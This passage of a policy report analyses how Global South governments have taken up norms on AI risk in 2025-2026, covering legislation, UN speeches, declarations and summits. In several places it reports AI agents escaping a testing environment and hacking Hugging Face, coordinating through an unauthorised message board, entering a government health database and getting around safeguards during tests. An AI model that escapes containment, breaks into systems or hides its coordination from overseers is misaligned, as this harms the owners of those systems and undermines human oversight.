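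The panel is a channel for learning, because it gives every government the same free evidence. The dialogue depends more on emulation and has had less time to work. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues convened afterwards saw the dialogue as the first real chance for Southern governments to shape global AI rules, while others found the discussion too abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue.

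### European law in Latin American bills

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk, so that a system for screening job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

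Legislators in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have drafted AI bills modelled on European rules. Peru already has a 2023 law and a 2025 regulation, the region's first binding general AI rules. The bills and Peru's rules include the European risk tiers, banned uses and transparency duties, sometimes almost word for word. None includes the European computing threshold or rules on loss of control. Brazil's bill and Peru's law ban autonomous weapons, which is the closest any of them comes to addressing a catastrophic risk.

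Emulation would produce close copying, so it doesn't explain why the Brazilian and Chilean bills left out Europe's rules for general-purpose models. Timing explains part of the omission, because the jurists who drafted Brazil's bill delivered their text in December 2022, a year before European negotiators settled those rules. But the European text was ready when Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024. Chilean legislators may have seen no need for rules on models that nobody in Chile builds. Such rules could still apply to foreign models sold there, as Europe's do to foreign models sold in the EU.

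Brazil's drafters borrowed the phrase "systemic risk" but gave it a different meaning. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025) quotes a version that defines it as the possible harmful effects of a general-purpose system with a significant impact on fundamental rights, whereas the European definition begins with what a model can do. A Brazilian regulator could stretch the local definition to cover a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, since such a weapon would affect people's rights. But the definition contains no measure, such as computing power, that would prompt the regulator to examine the model before anyone used it. Acharya might call this localisation, because Brazil has a long tradition of writing rights into law. It removes the part of the norm that campaigners on frontier AI most want.

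The bill has also moved slowly. Brasil de Fato reported that a Senate committee failed to vote on it in 2024 after lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and resistance from the right. Google and Meta were among the bill's opponents, according to another Brasil de Fato article. The Senate passed it in December 2024. In July 2026 Congress postponed the lower house vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By the start of October deputies had 37 other proposals to consider alongside it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

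The AI bill was still stalled on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies whom the government has begun to call the big-tech caucus, after the older caucuses for farming, the Bible and guns. He says the group also delayed a bill that would put the largest platforms under special competition rules, which one of its members, Nikolas Ferreira, attacked as a route to censorship. The caucus did not stop the competition bill in the lower house, which had passed it and sent it to the Senate by 4 December, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). President Lula's government had proposed that bill, whereas the AI bill began in the Senate. The AI bill also deals with copyright, which gives it more opponents.

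The European example has become less useful to the bill's supporters. In 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, so a Brazilian deputy who wants to wait can now cite the EU too.

### Offers from China, the United States and the companies

China's prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 but got no formal agreement. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding document, including ten from Africa, twelve from Asia, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The same article reports that Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 research projects in developing countries and to provide training as well, whereas Euronews described 5,000 training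 places, which would be worth far less.

Xi's message includes safety. He asked the Shanghai conference how people could ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions, and China's planning agency listed security governance among the eight areas of its action plan. But he mainly offered what governments had ranked first in the Geneva consultations. This is inducement, which scholars of diffusion usually treat as a mild form of coercion. The terms have no obvious drawback for members yet, but one may emerge if cheap Chinese systems become hard to replace or if Beijing expects their votes at the UN.

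The American offer is more openly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. The State Department launched Pax Silica that December to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths among friendly countries. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined at its second summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, and 34 countries signed a statement with the United States supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Panama's ports will host the first pilot project, a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Competition is the main mechanism, since a country outside the group may fear losing investment to a neighbour inside it.

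Governments seem to regard these offers as compatible with the safety norms, and none of the commitments below excludes the others. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva. Costa Rica hosted the Belén conference on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it joined both Pax Silica and the Delhi declaration. Brazil signed at Bletchley and in Shanghai, and France invited it to the G7 summit in June.

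Technology companies increasingly take part in the same meetings as governments. France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to lunch with the leaders at that G7 summit, where India, Kenya and Egypt were also guests. In July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of Salesforce, Marc Benioff, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the head of the International Telecommunication Union. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. At its first meeting, the commission prioritized the 2.2 billion people still offline.

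This is a reasonable priority for Togo, and it also suits companies that sell chips and cloud services. They don't need to argue against testing rules in such a forum, because the agenda makes those rules unlikely to come up. Not all of the companies oppose rules. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the commission, and his company has spent years warning governments about severe risks.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them only on 1 July. Southern buyers had reason to notice a weakness in the American sales pitch, because foreign customers had no say in the decision. Mottley, by contrast, wants buyers to have an emergency cut-off. Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official, argued that the embargo had damaged Washington's hopes of exporting American AI.

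## What have Global South governments said and done about AI risk?

Mottley's demand for an emergency cut-off was unusually specific. Most Global South leaders who talked about AI in 2026 spoke in general terms, and a government that expresses concern may never act on it. Five steps lead from talk to action, and each usually requires more from a government than the one before.

1. Raising the issue. A leader describes AI as a danger in a speech.
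2. Endorsing a text. The government adds its name to a declaration.
3. Creating an institution. Officials set up a body with staff and a budget to study or test AI.
4. Passing a binding rule. Companies or public agencies have to obey it.
5. Enforcing the rule. Officials block, fine or delay a product and accept the cost.

The table gives examples for each step. It separates the severe dangers of frontier AI, such as loss of control and help with weapons, from harms people already suffer, because a government can be at a different step for each.

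| Step | Severe dangers of frontier AI | Harms people already suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Barbados, Pakistan | Most governments |
| Endorsing a text | Bahrain, Kenya, Sierra Leone, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Brazil, El Salvador, Indonesia, Kenya, Morocco |
| Creating an institution | India, Kenya, Singapore | Data protection and consumer agencies, as in Brazil and Nigeria |
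| Passing a binding rule | No clear case | Peru, Vietnam |
| Enforcing it | No clear case | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia |

The five governments in the second row's right-hand column belong to a coalition to protect children from AI, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*. Vietnam's first AI law took effect in March 2026.

The best examples of enforcement come from Southeast Asia. In January 2026 Indonesia, and then Malaysia, blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after users made it produce sexual images of real people. Both restored access within a month, after the company promised safeguards. Officials acted without an AI law, using existing rules on online content, much as Brazil's data protection authority had used a privacy law against Meta.

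These officials were responding to complaints about things that had already happened. No Southern government is known to have refused a model because outside testers found a dangerous ability in it, and Northern governments have done little of this either.

Some commitments are hard to classify. In July 2026, six Francophone West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI, in an initiative led by the advocacy organisation Niyel (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). This is an endorsement, since each country would still have to turn the framework into its own rules. Ten days later, Senegal signed the agreement that founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization (Ndongo, 2026, *le Sénégal devient membre fondateur de l'Organisation mondiale de coopération sur l'IA*). Senegal helped create an institution by signing,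 but the organisation mainly promises access to AI, so this is weak evidence of concern about the dangers.

### What leaders said in New York

The General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026 included dozens of speeches about AI. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, which France arranged as the Council's president that month. Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

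Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected Southern governments' positions in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. They chose a sentence or two from each speech, so the emphasis is partly theirs.

Speaking for President Bola Tinubu at the 81st United Nations General Assembly, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform health care, education and farming. AI was one of several subjects in the address, which opens with armed conflict and trust in international institutions (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Shettima objected to paranoia about AI rather than to any specific rule, so Nigeria could still support a testing rule later.

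Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was the only one of these leaders to argue against early rules as such. He promised "the commitment to not regulate preemptively" and argued that controls on AI innovation give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He also offered limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. If he meant a cap on damages, he disagrees with Mottley, who thinks a laboratory should pay when its agent hacks a bank.

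Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a slowdown could let a few countries or companies control access. Campaigners could meet his condition. A limit on how powerful new models may be would probably satisfy Dar better than a halt to training, because a halt would leave the leading companies with their customers. Pakistan had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, another technology in which stronger powers were ahead.

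India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. He also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which suggests that India hopes to supply AI to other countries. This position would be consistent with tests by India's own institute, but not with mandatory inspection by foreign evaluators unless Indian experts could inspect foreign models in return.

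Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention to serve as "a common international legal framework for AI." Türkiye is not in the G77, and many people would not count it as part of the Global South, but a convention would be the most binding measure any of these speakers proposed. How much it restrained anyone would depend on its terms, including whether it covered armed drones, which Türkiye exports.

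Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also wanted regulation. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Brazil's own AI bill was then stalled in the lower house of Congress.

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo connected AI with minerals. "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules," said Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, linking this to the continent's mineral wealth and to processing more of it in Africa. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt. Both asked for influence and industry, not for limits on what developers may build. Minerals might get African governments a seat at the negotiations, but those governments would then have to decide whether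 to use their influence there to promote safety.

Suminwa also said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, used nearly the same words the next day. UN officials had been warning of an AI divide for years, so the resemblance looks like emulation. Such borrowed wording would show a norm spreading, but this norm concerns access to AI rather than AI risk.

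### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September, the day before the general debate opened, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders backed it at launch. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), they were Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland.

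Five of the 20 countries that signed belong to the G77. Three of them, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich, which leaves Kenya and South Africa as the only developing countries in the ordinary sense. Türkiye and Kazakhstan also signed. No Latin American or Caribbean country signed at launch, and neither did Nigeria, India or Indonesia.

The signatories wrote that recent AI systems had got around safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests.

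The first request was for companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", though none of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring this. The second was for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. The third was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems crossed agreed thresholds of capability.

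The call partly reflects what Southern governments usually ask for. In the version on the Finnish president's website, the leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That sentence may have made it easier for Cyril Ramaphosa to sign, three days before his foreign minister demanded a larger role for Africa. But it includes no commitment to provide money or computing power.

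### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 people on 9 November, many of them by video, and got companies as well as governments to sign the Paris Call. Six governments signed on the first day, and Bahrain was the only one from the Global South, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at the start. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments for the following day, including Sierra Leone, Japan and Britain. Sierra Leone had hosted the West African meeting on autonomous weapons in 2024, so it has a habit of joining such efforts early.

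Governments that sign the Paris Call promise more than those that sign the Finnish-Norwegian one. They agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive parts, and to build a shared public store of test methods. They also commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels, and they recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Several of these promises require an authority able to judge safety standards. Unlike France, Sierra Leone doesn't have one and would have to build it or rely on someone else's.

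The companies' promises are weaker in places. Developers agree to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which leaves them wide discretion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, the French group behind the red-lines campaign, thought the declaration was too weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

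Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign, however, and all three sell to African and Caribbean customers. Sierra Leone's government, for example, can now ask them about a promise they made directly to it. That is useful for what Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, even if the promise has many loopholes.

### How close is a norm cascade?

Whether governments have passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative threshold of 65 states on AI depends on what one counts.

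| Count | States | As a share of 65 | What a government had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who raised AI concerns, September 2026 | 135 | 208% | Mention it in New York |
| Delhi declaration, by 21 February 2026 | 86 | 132% | Endorse voluntary measures |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, by 20 November 2026 | 32 | 49% | Support testing and shared incident reports |
| Paris Call, by 23 November 2026 | 18 | 28% | Promise to publish findings and protect whistleblowers |
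| Binding agreement on frontier AI | 0 | 0% | Change the law |

Gill, the UN envoy, gave the figure of 135 leaders and compared it with three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation counted 128 of 194 statements in the general debate, against five delegations four years earlier. The two counts probably differ slightly because they include different meetings. If there were three such leaders in 2017 and five in 2022, almost all the growth came after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

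Both numbers measure attention. The count of statements that mention AI includes Milei's speech, in which he argued against regulating it in advance, and Trump's, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. It would also include a speech by a leader who only wanted cheaper chips. Attention is necessary for a norm, and AI is certainly getting it, but the threshold refers to adoption of the norm.

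Support probably shrinks as texts become more demanding, as the table suggests, but the texts had been open for different lengths of time. The Finnish-Norwegian call grew from 20 states to 32 in two months, while the more demanding Paris Call grew from six to 18 in two weeks, about four times as fast. Some of that speed must come from the rush that follows any launch, and the Paris Call's growth was slowing by late November, from 17 states on 20 November to 18 three days later.

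Twenty-seven countries signed the ministers' statement on severe AI risks in Seoul in 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, including ten G77 members: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Only Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates were also on the Finnish-Norwegian list at launch, which makes the picture less encouraging for campaigners.

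Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, 27 signed in Seoul, and 32 have supported the Finnish-Norwegian call. Only invited governments could sign the first two texts, so their totals could not have grown much. The new call is open to every government, but after three years of summits, panels and alarming incidents it has attracted only four more than signed at Bletchley. Some of the states that signed in Seoul may have joined the call since its launch, and others may think they have already made the same commitment. Either way, if a norm cascade were under way, support should have grown faster.

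### The Bridgetown summit

In September, reporters asked Guterres why he did not hold an AI summit during the high-level week, when many leaders would be in New York. He said there was no time to prepare one properly and that it would need to involve governments, companies, scientists and civil society, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Two months later he and Mottley co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown.

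The UN expected about 150 participants, some online. They included ministers from Norway and Finland, executives from AI companies, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers also expected Chinese experts. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers had left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. Both decisions made it easier for governments to attend.

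In a brief on capacity-building released the day before, the UN panel had highlighted the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Guterres argued in his opening remarks that countries' ability to manage AI risks was deeply unequal. In a conversation with Mottley, he said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and then that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Most of the governments in the room, like Microsoft's shareholders, would welcome that faster spread.

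Guterres closed the summit by asking member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He proposed that it cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He wants states to develop it within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it. The next obvious occasions to discuss it are the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and a Swiss summit in Geneva that June.

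The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call's main request was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

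The Call to Action mentions safety in its title, but its text is about investment. Guterres's framework is mostly about safety and has no text yet. The two could support each other, because a country needs computing power to test models, but donors could also pay for chips without supporting the framework. Mottley told reporters that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded her country's joint call with Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But her ministry summed up the main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly, which is much milder than mandatory testing.

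### How would a "kill switch" work?

Mottley accepted the idea of an emergency cut-off, which a questioner called a "kill switch", and said that as a buyer she had to be "capable of saying, that's it. No more", allAfrica reported.

A contract could give Barbados the power to shut down a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can stop serving a customer at any time. Developers who signed the Paris Call already promise to be able to shut down models within their control, but they decide when to do so, and Mottley wants the buyer to be able to decide too. A third party can also cut off access, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models that foreign customers were using.

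A condition of sale covers only what the government buys. Cutting off banks and individuals with their own subscriptions would take a law or an order to internet providers, which is roughly how Indonesia blocked Grok. Nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded. And if a hospital had come to depend on the model, cutting it off would cause a second emergency, so the switch is worth having only if the hospital can run without the model for a while.

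Mottley's answer about compensation may matter more in practice. Signatories of the Paris Call accept that the law should settle responsibility for "large-scale damages". A bank hack that would be a small loss in California could be a disaster for Barbados. If governments ever write that promise into law, small states will need to make sure that damage is measured relative to the size of the victim's economy.

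### Barbados, Kenya and Nigeria

A foreign norm can have five outcomes, and the table shows which one each government comes closest to on independent testing of frontier models.

| | Barbados | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on frontier AI | Absent from Bletchley and from the Finnish-Norwegian list at launch | Signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, and the Finnish-Norwegian call at launch | Signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, absent from the Finnish-Norwegian list at launch |
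| Institution | None for testing, but co-host of a summit | AI safety institute | Regulators for data and consumer protection |
| Its own contribution | A buyer's right to cut off a model | Test tasks on fraud, and tests in Kiswahili | A public refusal of "paranoia" |
| Closest outcome | Rival norm, at an early stage | Signature, with some localisation | Signature without practice |

Barbados has made the most distinctive proposal, although it has the least institutional machinery for AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the General Assembly that AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and two months later she brought the discussion to Bridgetown. She proposes that governments buying AI have a contractual right to cut off a model. This responds to the same fear as independent testing, but it protects the buyer after something has gone wrong, while testing is meant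 to catch the problem first. Barbados does not oppose testing, so the two could coexist. The proposal will become a norm only if other governments start putting it in their contracts. Macron's suggestion that companies accept the Paris principles before they sell in a country is similar enough to make that possible.

Kenya has signed nearly every international statement on AI. Besides the texts on frontier AI, it signed the milder Paris summit statement of 2025, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and it joined the coalition on child protection. Because it signs so readily, each signature is weak evidence of commitment. Its membership of the international network of AI safety institutes and the fraud and phishing tasks its staff wrote are better evidence, because they took work. They mark the beginning of localisation, in which local content is added around an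 unchanged core. There is no sign that Kenyan officials have tested a model themselves and acted on the result.

In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a foreign project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded and that paid Kenyans in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned. A court later ordered the project to delete the data. If the Kenyan institute reported a dangerous flaw in a model, the government would have a precedent for stopping the model's use.

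Nigeria is the hardest to classify. Its AI strategy scores high on safety, and in 2024 it agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, but in a 2026 speech its vice-president dismissed paranoia. These positions are compatible if Nigerian officials take the dangers seriously but think other people exaggerate them. Nigeria has no testers of frontier models and has made no decisions about one, so it has done little on this norm beyond signing agreements. It has not tried to recruit other governments against testing, so it is not an organised opponent.

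Nigeria might arrive at AI testing through its own regulatory experience. Its consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over the handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the next year. Most signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call have not treated an American company as strictly. A Nigerian official could propose assessing AI models case by case, as the country did when approving GM crops, without mentioning catastrophe. That would be a stronger commitment than anything Nigeria has signed on AI.

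## Did the advocacy networks cause the change?

Timing alone doesn't show that the advocacy networks caused governments' concern about AI. Five delegations raised AI at the General Assembly in 2022, and 128 did in 2026. Over the same four years, PauseAI grew from nothing to more than 15 national groups, and the red-lines campaign collected hundreds of prominent supporters. But hundreds of millions of people also began using chatbots, AI models became able to break into computers, and governments started holding AI summits. Any of these developments could also have raised official concern.

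The order of events helps a little. Kenya accepted the idea of safety testing at Bletchley in November 2023, fifteen months before Pause AI Kenya started, so the chapter did not cause Kenya's signing of the Bletchley Declaration. The order is much less useful for 2026, because the possible causes occurred close together.

| Date | Event | Explanation it could support |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Maria Ressa announces the call for red lines at the UN | Advocacy |
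| February 2026 | PauseAI members email officials before the Delhi summit, where ministers meet safety scientists | Advocacy or learning |
| 1 July 2026 | The UN's scientific panel publishes its first report | Learning |
| 11 to 13 July 2026 | An OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face | Events |
| Mid-September 2026 | Heads of leading AI companies call for slower development | Events |
| 21 September 2026 | The UN panel publishes a brief on the break-in, and Finland and Norway launch their call | Events or learning |
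| 23 September 2026 | Scientists and company heads address the Security Council | Any of these |

### Tracing the steps

Political scientists deal with this problem by process tracing. They check whether each step between a suspected cause and an outcome left the evidence it should have. For a government's statement on AI, they would look for contacts between campaigners and the people who drafted it, wording the drafters borrowed, and officials' own accounts of why they wrote what they did. Egziabher's history of the Cartagena Protocol, which names the outsiders who helped the African negotiators, is a good example of such an account.

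Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to stay in contention, and a "smoking-gun test", which nearly proves an explanation that passes it. If campaigners caused a government to change its text, they must have reached it before the change, so checking the timing is a hoop test. A memo in which a minister wrote that a campaigner's briefing persuaded her would pass a smoking-gun test.

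Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that campaigners caused a ministry to add a testing clause, and then finds that the clause uses one of their phrases. If the phrase is already common, it might appear 80 per cent of the time when campaigners were responsible and 60 per cent of the time when they weren't. The chance that they were responsible becomes

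(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36.

The shared phrase barely changes the probability that campaigners caused the policy change. An internal memo crediting the campaigners would be much stronger evidence. Officials seldom write such memos, so a researcher might find one 20 per cent of the time when campaigners were responsible and 1 per cent of the time when they weren't. If the probability starts at about 30 per cent, finding a memo raises it to about 90 per cent, while searching and finding none lowers it only to about 26 per cent.

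### What campaigners can show

PauseAI's evidence consists mostly of its members' activities. Its French chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, its German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 60 policymakers signed its British chapter's open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. All of this happened in Europe, as did the closest thing to a result. PauseAI says its February 2026 conference at the European Parliament led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest restricting AI development above certain capability levels.

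PauseAI's email campaign before the Delhi summit was the first for which it could count participants, but its appeal for funds gives no figures for replies from politicians or changed positions. Having a PauseAI chapter does not predict what a Southern government will do. Nigeria, which has one, was the only Southern country in that campaign, and seven months later its vice-president dismissed "paranoia" about AI at the General Assembly. Kenya, which also has a chapter, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at launch, but so did South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which have none.

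There seems to be no public record of a Global South official changing a text on frontier AI after contact with campaigners or experts. The nearest cases are Rwanda and Ghana, whose national AI strategies The Future Society worked on with Germany's development agency. The Future Society now helps run the red-lines campaign, but this work came before the campaign, offered technical help rather than pressure, and concerned how to use AI for development. It does show that an organisation can reach the people who draft policy by offering them something they need.

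The lack of a documented case should only slightly reduce confidence that advocacy caused the change, because diplomats rarely publish their drafts or thank lobbyists.

A government's use of campaigners' wording is better evidence of their influence, though here the wording comes from an older movement. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that applications of AI without "meaningful human control" should be prohibited, according to APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. The campaign group Article 36 began circulating that phrase in 2013. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also asking the Council to keep advanced AI under meaningful human control. A minister who used the phrase now could have picked it up from campaigners or from OpenAI.

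### Break-ins and warnings from the companies

The strongest alternative explanation is that governments reacted to events rather than to advocacy. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for several days before the company noticed, and the FBI became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation reports that the UN panel's September brief described how a swarm of agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board.

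UN Secretary-General Guterres had the brief in hand the next day when he opened the general debate and asked for "the responsible pacing of AI", as Borenstein (2026) recounts in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. A day later, Pakistan's foreign minister said that pacing must not become gatekeeping. The minister's staff may have written the line before Guterres spoke. Either way, "pacing" was the word Guterres and the industry used, while PauseAI asks for a "pause" and the rights groups for a "moratorium". Even the word "pause" is weak evidence of who influenced a speaker. Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, told a panel in Delhi that governments should occasionally pause to test and audit, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

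But events can't explain how the concern began. In September 2025, ten months before the break-in, speakers at the Security Council were already warning that misused AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the UN's record of the debate. allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate* reports that Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, called there for urgent international regulation. Guterres had raised AI in his first address to the Assembly, about a decade before his last.

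Pakistan is a useful case because its ministers spoke at the Council in both years. In 2025 Asif warned that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly", and in 2026 Pakistan complained about gatekeeping, so it feared exclusion both times. The question of whether companies should slow down was new in 2026. The incidents and the companies' reaction to them are a plausible reason for that change.

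The Finnish and Norwegian leaders mentioned AI systems breaking into real systems. None of the lines that Jahangir and Hendrix selected from Global South speeches mentions a break-in, although a fuller reading might find some that do. The incidents may therefore have mattered most to officials in Helsinki, Oslo and New York, who wrote the texts that governments such as Kenya and South Africa then signed.

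Developers also made their case to governments directly. At the Council's meeting on 23 September, Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for common ways of measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models. Together, Altman and Amodei supported some version of every AI risk norm except a pause, so a Southern diplomat who heard them could have learned about these ideas without a campaigner.

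In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), one Southern minister, Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora, explains what she was responding to. She cites the company heads' calls to slow down and a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that many institutions depend on the same few AI models. She does not credit any campaign. But she wrote the article with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want companies to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which is more than most Southern governments have asked for. A reader cannot tell which of them proposed this requirement.

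The pair also write that the warnings did not surprise them, as they had already led the discussion of safety at the UN dialogue in Geneva, held the week before the break-in. The summer's events seem to have given Costa Rica's minister an occasion to state a view she already held.

### Learning from other governments

Officials often say they learned from other governments or international bodies. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay say that Costa Rica anchored its AI strategy in international frameworks instead of inventing its own. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, explained the ASEAN AI Safety Network by pointing to online scams and deepfakes, and to Malaysia's turn as chair of ASEAN in 2025. He was speaking on a panel in Delhi with Jaan Tallinn, who was asking for a slowdown. Malaysia had begun work on the network the year before, so the panel does not show that campaigners prompted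 it, even though they could count it as contact with a Southern minister.

*The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), a paper given at the British International Studies Association's conference on 4 June, goes further. It claims that national AI policies, and the new state agencies that came with them, spread without any push from international organisations. More than 60 countries have published such policies since 2016, including over two dozen in the developing world. The claim would contradict the usual account in international relations, in which champions from the North bring new policies to the South.

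The paper combines process tracing with a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which sorts the words in a large set of documents into topics. LDA treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities attached, and each document as a mixture of topics:

P(word in document) = sum over topics of P(word in topic) × P(topic in document).

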